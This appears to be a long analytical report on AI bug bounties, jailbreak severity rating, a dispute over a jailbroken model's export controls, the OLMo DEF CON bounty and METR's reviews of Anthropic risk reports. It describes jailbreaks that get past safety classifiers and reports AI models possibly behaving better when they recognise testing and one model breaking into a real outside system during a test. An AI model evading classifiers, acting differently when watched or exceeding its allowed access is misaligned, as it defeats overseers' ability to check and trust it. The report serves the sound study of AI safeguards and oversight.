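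### What the non-disclosure agreement hides

Everyone in the biology program signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the 2025 and April 2026 terms, it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone who read about a working jailbreak could use it until OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the model's answers to it might contain dangerous instructions.

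But knowing how many people searched, and for how long, would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI could publish those figures, though it doesn't appear to have done so. Its announcements give no results for any version, so outsiders don't know whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak.

Without knowing how many people searched and for how long, outsiders would learn very little even from a search that found nothing. If nobody has won the reward after 100 people searched for 30 hours each, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If only ten people searched for five hours each, the limit would be about one per 17 hours. Anthropic, by contrast, published its estimate of the hours.

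Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI doubled the $25,000 reward on July 9, which weakly suggests that no one had won it by then. Under the April terms, only the first person to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 would be paid, so OpenAI would have had little reason to raise the reward if someone had already won. But the July announcement doesn't mention a limit of one winner, so OpenAI may have begun paying for more than one jailbreak.

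Secrecy may also keep good hunters away. OpenAI's security program originally barred hunters from publishing the flaws they reported, and Katie Moussouris told TechTarget that "the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs in exchange for pay that isn't guaranteed". She added that flaws OpenAI chose not to fix could still be dangerous, and that the public should know about them. If she is right about the best researchers, finding no flaws in a secret search is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in an open search of the same length.

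OpenAI has since become more open about conventional flaws. Under its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), once it has a fix, it agrees on a disclosure date with the person who reported the flaw. It also assigns CVE identifiers to some flaws, but not to jailbreaks or hallucinations, and generally not to flaws on its own servers. ChatGPT runs mostly on those servers, so outsiders can't count its flaws from public records as they did for Chrome and Firefox.

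### Google's and Microsoft's rules on content

Google opened a separate reward program for its AI products in October 2025, having already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Microsoft has paid for flaws in its AI assistant Copilot since 2023, and its *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000. The table compares how the three companies treat the same flaws.

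| Flaw | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's text makes an AI product leak a user's private data | Up to $7,500, if it works at least half the time | Up to $15,000 | Up to $8,000 as prompt injection |
| A universal jailbreak for dangerous biology questions | Up to $50,000, for accepted applicants | No reward | No reward, but staff may investigate |
| A jailbreak that produces rude language | No reward | No reward | No reward, but staff may investigate |

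Google's program is simpler for hunters than OpenAI's. Google used to handle abuse of its AI products separately from security flaws, and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $100 to $13,337. Now a single panel reviews both and pays the highest reward that either set of rates allows, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Hunters therefore don't lose money because of how a flaw is classified.

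Google leaves out jailbreaks and other content problems because it believes a reward program is the wrong format for them. It asks people to use the feedback button inside each product, which records the model version and the context its safety teams need to retrain the model. Google has good reason to collect this information, but that doesn't rule out paying for it. Microsoft, for example, asks Copilot bounty hunters to include a conversation ID in their reports so staff can look up the exchange.

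Piao and colleagues quote two other reasons Google has given. One is that preventing jailbreaks entirely "may be completely infeasible". The same is true of software flaws in general, and Google pays for reports of those. Piao and colleagues note the parallel, but also suggest that companies giving this reason are selling products they know they can never fully fix.

Google's other reason is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Microsoft likewise refuses to pay for prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. This principle makes sense for conventional security, which aims to protect customers from one another, but it fails when the output could help the user hurt people outside the conversation, for example with a biological weapon. OpenAI's biology program pays for flaws of this kind, and Microsoft lists dangerous biological information among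 the content problems it wants reported.

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all ask whether the model added anything to what was already public. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that were available online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. This test stops hunters from earning rewards for trivial results, but it can be hard to apply, because a model may combine scattered public facts into a usable plan even though each fact is easy to find. Microsoft's rules allow for this by covering tools or instructions that a model has put together if the result isn't readily available.

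Critics think these programs leave out too much. *FLARE-AI* (2026) objects that some are invitation-only and that many exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the reported incidents involving the companies they studied, but only 5 percent of companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news stories, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a stolen model.

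Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track such problems through dedicated channels and share data with outside researchers, but they don't say that companies should pay for reports. For bias in particular, their approach seems the better remedy, because a single biased answer proves little, and a company can measure bias more reliably by testing thousands of answers than by paying people for the worst ones they find.

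Some reports may also fall outside both companies' bounties. Microsoft tells people hunting for bugs in Copilot to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public programs don't pay for jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak in Copilot could ask Microsoft to investigate it as a content problem, or report it to OpenAI without a reward.

Microsoft's rules also suggest a practical obstacle to paying for reports about content. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that steals another user's data without a click is critical, and one that needs a click is a level lower. For content, staff decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation, without rating its severity. They consider how detailed the answer was, how easily someone could find the information elsewhere, and how the user interacted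 with the model.

A company that can't rate a flaw will struggle to price it. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biology program by choosing the questions in advance and paying for a full set of answers. It decides case by case how much to pay for a partial success.

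## The dispute over Claude Fable 5: who decides how serious a flaw is

In June 2026 the US government decided that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was serious enough to restrict the model, although the AI industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it three days later, and restored it on July 1 after nearly three weeks of argument about how serious the flaw was.

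### Release, withdrawal and return

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers that pass risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

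At the launch, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The company told customers, in a statement that ITPro quoted, that outside testing organisations had also failed to find one.

Within days, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, publicly claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including explosives. Anthropic disputed the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that getting past the model's own refusals does not disable the classifiers, which run separately.

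In a separate, unpublished finding, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of their report, the government applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

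Accounts differ on whether Pliny's claim contributed to the order. Anthropic mentions only the Amazon report, while CyberScoop wrote that reports from both Amazon and another researcher had alarmed officials. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) attributes the order to Pliny's jailbreak alone. Hall wrote it for 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty for flaws in AI products, four days after the order and before Anthropic published its timeline. The evidence that the Amazon report contributed is better, though Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the models. It told the Washington Examiner only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

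On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99 percent of cases.

### What the Amazon report showed

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials called their source a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable the model. It had some reason to hurry, because only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of those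 abilities, every day of delay would have helped attackers.

Anthropic argued in calls with officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that people could do the same with other models, and that it did not reveal a flaw in the safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Simplicity is an odd reason not to worry, since simple jailbreaks are easier for attackers to find and use. The company's case therefore depended on the comparison with other models.

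Anthropic later tested that comparison. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic named eight models that it tested on the exploit, and all of them, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its model back, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. A bigger limitation is the code the researchers used. Katie Moussouris, who read the report, says it consisted of open-source programs with known flaws and new programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. Weaker models found the same flaws, so the tests don't show what the method would have produced on code whose flaws only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to such a model,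 but it describes no test on harder code.

### Moussouris's case against the controls

Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bounties, now runs the consulting firm Luta Security. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that Fable 5 had only done what defenders need: it repaired faulty code, explained why the repair mattered, and wrote tests to confirm that the repair worked. She expected foreign and freely downloadable models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 within months, so attackers would soon have the same abilities anyway.

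Moussouris also had a precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on arms and technology exports. In 2013 it added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

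Moussouris was a well-qualified witness but not an ideal one. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report privately, though she said the company was not paying her, according to an article that Willison (2026) quotes. She also appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to rescind the controls, according to Techzine, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not seen the report. Their appeal shows how much defenders valued the models, but it is not evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. Moussouris had found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk, according to Kahn (2026).

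Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figure of 99 percent suggests that she was wrong about the fix, at least for this one method. But she was right about the effect on defenders, because Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more.

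Anthropic's own evidence also makes the benefit of the fix doubtful. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore probably does very little to stop an attacker from finding those flaws. It is more useful if it also blocks variations of the method that would have worked on harder code.

### Why a bypass can be harmless

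Anthropic explains the episode by saying that the Amazon researchers had got into a "safety margin". Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and requests become dangerous at around 70. The company could block everything above 70, but it blocks everything above 40 to leave a safety margin, because the classifier makes mistakes. A user who gets an answer to a request that should have scored 50 has beaten the classifier without learning anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which made such bypasses more likely to turn up.

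Users see only that the model refused a request and then answered it. They can't see where the margin ends, so a minor bypass looks the same to them as the beginning of a serious one. Anthropic can look up the original conversations and compare other models, but it also has a product to sell. The government therefore had to choose between trusting Anthropic and doing the tests itself, and it imposed the controls before the results of any such tests were public.

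### What 1,000 hours entitled Anthropic to say

Amazon's finding was consistent with the bounty result, because Anthropic had claimed only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's earlier bounties paid little or nothing for narrow jailbreaks. If the Fable 5 bounty had similar terms, hunters had little reason to look for the kind of flaw that led to the shutdown.

The search was also fairly small. A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, and at most about a third of the time participants spent on Anthropic's 2024 prototype. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 330 hours.

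Government experts had already got further than the bounty hunters. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Expert Insights describes the institute's work on Fable 5 as early progress towards a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic could still accurately say that nobody had found one.

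But that statement lost its qualification as it spread. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that the US government, the UK institute and other organisations had tested the models for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A reader of that sentence would think the institute had made no progress. For someone deciding whether a determined attacker could break Fable 5, the institute's few days of testing were more informative than the bounty's 1,000 hours.

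0DIN's results also make the bounty look less impressive. According to Hall, the company ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on its release day, and 11 worked, far fewer than the 130 that had worked against Opus 4.7 and the 91 against Opus 4.8. Hall calls 11 a minimum, because the suspension cut the testing short. But he doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks got the model to reveal, so they could all be as minor as Anthropic says Pliny's was. 0DIN also sells a scanner that runs such tests.

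Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company, so the criticism that it oversold the bounty applies more to the publicity than to the wording. Anthropic could have prevented much of the confusion by reporting the institute's progress in the same sentence as the bounty result, along with how many hunters took part, how much they could earn and how close the best of them came. It had published most of those details for its earlier classifiers.

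### The draft severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

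Staff score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth of gain** is how many kinds of target or attack the same method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
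- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the method into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public method gets the full score, and one that a trusted person has reported in confidence gets 0.

Staff add the four scores to get a provisional level, but a jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is always rated CJS-0. They may raise the provisional level but never lower it. For example, they might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the company had no quick way to block it.

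The rule against lowering a level stops a company from reducing a rating that embarrasses it, but the company can still be too lenient when it gives the four scores. The capability gain score matters most because a 0 ends the process.

Adding the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that few people would call equally serious. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 and at least 1 on each of the other criteria totals 4 or more. One that gives attackers expert-level help but scores 0 on everything else totals exactly 4. Anthropic's staff could correct this by raising the level of the second jailbreak, but then the rating would depend on their judgment and not on the formula.

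### One jailbreak through all four criteria

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model with safeguards search email servers for vulnerabilities. The model finds several kinds of flaw that no other available model can find, but half of its findings are false alarms. The method takes about 30 attempts by someone skilled at prompting, and the researcher tells only the model's developer.

Capability gain is high but below 4 because an attacker needs expertise to tell real flaws from false ones. Breadth is low but above 0 because the method works on several kinds of flaw in one kind of software. Ease of weaponization is low because the method takes skill and repeated attempts, and discoverability is 0.

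A month later, someone else finds the method and posts it online with a script that automates the 30 attempts. A year later, a free model can find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

| | When the researcher reports it | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | 0 |
| Breadth of gain | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Not scored |
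| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not scored |
| Result | Lowest total of the first two | Higher total | CJS-0 |

The jailbroken model's rating first rises because attackers have an easier way to use it, then falls to nothing because they no longer need it, though the model itself hasn't changed.

### Why a jailbreak's rating depends on other models

Engineers commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with a public standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access or help from a victim the attack requires, and how much damage it can do. This score stays the same over time, though users can adjust it according to whether working attacks exist. The score does not depend on what an attacker could do elsewhere.

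Severity ratings for ordinary software don't need to consider whether other systems have similar flaws, because the harm comes from access to a particular system. If a flaw in a bank's website exposes customers' accounts, those customers are no safer because another bank has a similar flaw. A jailbreak mostly gives an attacker an ability, which is worth less if the attacker can get it from another model. Anthropic is right to take this into account, and CNAS includes a similar criterion in its own proposal.

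Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would score 0 for capability gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw. SecurityBrief UK reports that under the draft, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task.

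Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should try to block. It wants them to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and it treats searches for the rest as low-risk. But a classifier has to judge a request before anyone knows what flaws the code contains or which other models could find them, which is one reason Anthropic needs such a wide margin. The classifiers also aim to block hacking, penetration testing and bug bounty work until Anthropic has better ways to verify who is asking, so hunters who look for flaws in other companies' software can't use the model for much of their work.

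Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what other models already offer attackers creates two problems. If each new model is only 10 percent more helpful to attackers than the best one already available, a jailbreak of any of them will show a small gain. After ten such models, the latest would be about 2.6 times as helpful to attackers as the model they started with, even if no jailbreak along the way was rated high. The least careful company could also set the standard for all the others, because once it sells a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaking another company's model gives attackers little they don't already have.

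The draft is therefore more useful for deciding how fast one company should respond to one jailbreak than for measuring how dangerous AI models have become. A rating also means little without its date and a list of the models staff compared.

If a company paid rewards by severity, the risk of a falling rating would discourage hunters from keeping a jailbreak secret in the hope of a better price, because a competitor's new model could make it worthless.

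### Who should do the rating

CNAS published its proposal on June 26, four days before Anthropic outlined its own. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and rate how serious they are. The government would then choose a response to match the rating, from a patch to a shutdown.

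CNAS also uses four criteria. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many subjects a jailbreak covers, how dangerous the released content is, and how many people can get the method. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately. The UK institute's work on Fable 5 suggests that a separate score would be useful, since the jailbreak deepened in this way over a few days.

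The government would have less reason than Anthropic to underrate a jailbreak, and could compare models from companies that don't share information with each other. But officials may overrate jailbreaks, since the public will blame them more readily for an attack they failed to prevent than for a product they kept off the market. The June order is some evidence of this. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate.

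Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It also proposes to start blocking the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how severe they are. These measures would give officials more than verbal evidence next time, but they don't settle who decides when a company rates a jailbreak CJS-1 and the government thinks it is CJS-3.

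### The new program on HackerOne

Anthropic announced a HackerOne program on June 30 for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and opened it when the model returned in July. Its announcements invite researchers to submit potential jailbreaks for review but don't mention a reward. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the program in the same terms. The program therefore looks more like a disclosure program than a bounty. Under its rules, Anthropic's separate program for conventional vulnerabilities does pay if a report is detailed enough for staff to reproduce the flaw.

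An unpaid program may still get plenty of reports, as curl's did after it stopped paying. But professional hunters respond to money, and people like Pliny can get more attention by posting a jailbreak publicly than by sending it to Anthropic. A public post is worse on Anthropic's own scale because it raises the discoverability score from 0 to the maximum. A reward that required confidentiality until Anthropic had a fix would be a cheap way to prevent some of those posts.

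Fable 5's wide safety margin probably also means that many reports describe harmless bypasses. Under the severity scale, staff can deal with these quickly by giving the same task to several weaker models. If those models do equally well, staff can close the report as CJS-0 without scoring anything else. Much of this could be automated.

Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the program, including how many reports it has received or how it rated them. In June it said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

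### A report marked as resolved

On December 5, 2026, *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, described a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic had ignored reports of a jailbreak. In July, the researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's computer security centre had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's initial public offering, the researcher tried one again with the same prompts, and says that it still worked and that Anthropic did not answer the new reports.

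The researcher is probably Kuszmar. The Greek site links to a July article, and AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* names Kuszmar in its summary of that article. The complaint is about Anthropic's chatbots in general, and nothing in it shows that the reports went through the new HackerOne program.

Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak in July and then made it possible again with a later model or classifier, since retraining can weaken a defence against old attacks. Staff may have closed the report because they thought the answers contained nothing that wasn't already public, in which case "resolved" was a misleading label. Or they may have failed to fix it. Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public, and so far the researcher is the only source for the account. The company could check the claim in a few minutes by running the same prompts.

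## Outside searches for bad behavior in AI models: the OLMo bounty and METR's reviews

Models also fail people who aren't trying to get past their safeguards with a jailbreak. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two cases in which lawyers filed briefs containing court decisions that a chatbot had made up. Other failures may appear only in rare, high-stakes situations. For example, a model doing research inside an AI company might hide its mistakes from the people checking its work.

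Outsiders have searched for both kinds of failure, on very different terms. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI let anyone at a hacking conference look for flaws in its language model, OLMo, and paid for good reports. Anthropic has shown confidential assessments of its models to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and METR has published its opinion of those assessments.

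### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter ran a small forerunner of the OLMo bounty in 2021. The company had stopped using an algorithm that decided which part of a picture to show in a preview, after users found that it chose white faces over Black ones. It then offered prizes to people who could find other harms in the algorithm. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between July 30 and August 6 (Twitter, 2021). Twitter gave participants the algorithm's code and awarded $7,000 in prizes. The winners showed that the algorithm also put elderly people, disabled people and Arabic at a disadvantage (The Next Web, *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*, 2021).

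Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, had thought of the contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. Another Tech Brew (2021) article says that on June 16 she had an invitation to submit ideas for that year's conference in the first week of August, so the team had about seven weeks.

The algorithm was easy to test through a bounty because it did one thing, and participants could run the code on as many pictures as they liked to show that a bias was consistent. A chatbot does thousands of things, and people disagree about how it should do many of them.

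### Using the documentation as the rule book

The OLMo bounty also took place at DEF CON, starting on August 9, 2024. Over two days 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside.

The organisers first had to define a flaw. A website that lets a stranger change someone's email address is broken whatever its manual says, but a chatbot that gives legal advice might be doing what its makers intended. The organisers therefore counted behaviour as a flaw if it departed from the purpose and abilities described in OLMo's documentation. They wrote a new model card, a public document that describes a model's purpose and test results, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. According to the card, OLMo supported all the common uses of a language model, while a second model called WildGuard screened out harmful ones.

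A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each report described a significant flaw, supported it with evidence and contradicted the model card. If the panel accepted a report, it could pay the hunter and correct the card.

One participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's model card covered all common uses, which seemed to include legal advice. The participant showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The panel then added a sentence to the card saying that the model was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, since those lawyers had not checked whether the court decisions existed and would probably not have read a model card either.

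A more serious weakness of the definition is that the model's owner writes the documentation that reports are judged against. A vague card is hard to contradict, so a company that had to pay for every departure from its documentation would have a reason to promise very little. The Allen Institute did the opposite because it wanted to attract reports. McGregor and colleagues describe two ways to write a card. A company can claim that a model is good for everything and exclude uses as they prove unsafe, or it can list the permitted uses and treat the rest as unsupported. They think a combination is probably best. A list of permitted uses would tell users more, but it would also put most surprising behaviour out of scope.

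### One bad answer or a pattern

Most hunters at DEF CON were used to software, where one working attack proves a flaw, so they submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. The panel rejected many of these because OLMo was already known to fail sometimes, and one more failure didn't show that it failed more often than its documentation implied. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the panel's decisions to a small peer review.

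An invented example shows what the panel was asking for. Suppose the card claims that the filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests, and a hunter sends in 20 requests that got through. If the hunter made 400 attempts to collect them, the result is consistent with the claim, because 5 percent of 400 is 20. Now suppose the hunter instead tries 20 requests on one subject and 8 get through. If the filter stopped 95 percent of requests on that subject, a result at least this bad would happen about three times in a million. Even a hunter who had tried a hundred subjects before finding this one would have good evidence of a flaw.

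The panel could tell these cases apart because the bounty's software recorded every prompt and answer, so no one could hide failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

Turning away single prompts discouraged people, so during the first day the panel began paying $50 for an interesting prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Hunters then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each. By the end of the day the panel accepted jailbreaks only as part of a $500 report.

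The panel first refused one security engineer's single prompts, then paid for some of them, then changed the rules against him. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate broader failures and won two $500 awards and $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the $50 awards. They recommend that companies build their programs around systematic failures but find some way to recognise single examples, with limits to keep the program from becoming too generous.

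### What went wrong at DEF CON

The organisers had only three months to plan the event and built it from four separate pieces of software. None of these let hunters label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgments in a free-text box. McGregor and colleagues call such labels the most powerful addition they could make. Many hunters didn't know what a good report looked like, and the panel ended up answering their questions.

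The staff time almost certainly cost more than the prizes. If ten people (a guess) worked two eight-hour days at $75 an hour, their time cost $12,000 and came to 48 minutes per report. The panel saved time by checking first whether a flaw mattered and reading further only if it did. It sent most reports back at that first check.

While reading reports, the panel also discovered a mistake of its own. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system should have returned a fixed refusal, but the organisers had set it to send the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. Many of the successful attacks therefore exposed a flaw in how the two models were connected, a setup the participants could not see. Similarly, in Anthropic's prototype test, the one jailbreak that got every question answered relied on an error in the surrounding software.

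Some reports had no right answer, because whether a model's response was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it or on the country. A picture that is illegal in one country may be celebrated in another. The panel had legal experts on hand and looked up chemical formulas to see if they were dangerous. It could judge the reports partly because nearly all the participants were hackers with similar interests. A company whose product serves doctors, lawyers and schoolchildren would need many more kinds of expert, and McGregor and colleagues advise companies to prohibit any use for which they can't judge the reports.

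### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The people at DEF CON could see OLMo's documentation and its answers. METR has seen much more of Anthropic, but it has mostly checked the company's arguments about risk instead of looking for individual flaws. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR says whether it agrees. METR first did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

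| Published | Risk under review | Material from Anthropic | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, other internal material | Very low but not negligible |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Very low but not negligible, with weak points in the argument |
| May 2026 | Models up to Opus 4.6 automating research | Confidential material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
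| October 2026 | Misalignment, models of July 2026 | Internal version of the risk report only | Probably low, on inadequate evidence |
| November 2026 | Models of July 2026 automating research | Extensive confidential data | Low, but an early warning threshold may already have been crossed |

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, and that the bad behaviour Anthropic knows about would do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would have gone unnoticed. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so the company relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

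In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

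If the main reassurance is that models cannot do great harm, it will last only until they can, which may be soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk, which limits how much a finding of low risk should reassure anyone. If the methods would miss a high risk six times in ten, a reader who initially saw a 10 percent chance of high risk should lower that estimate only to about 6 percent after a finding of low risk. If they would miss it one time in twenty, the estimate should fall to about half a percent.

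### What the public version left out

Anthropic's public report omits some examples that METR saw in the internal version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way to find that out for themselves.

METR had already expressed doubts in a March review. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected there was more. It would have been less confident that the risk was very low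 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents, involving various Claude models, on July 30. That search missed the January one because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while putting together transcripts to share with METR.

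METR's suspicion in March was therefore sound, although it had milder misbehaviour in mind. The record that gave METR some comfort was clean partly because nobody had looked in the right place, just as a bounty program may get no reports because its hunters have left. METR also helped to find the incident without searching for it, because Anthropic had to gather its records for an outsider and then noticed what was missing.

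### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic chooses its reviewers and decides what they can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

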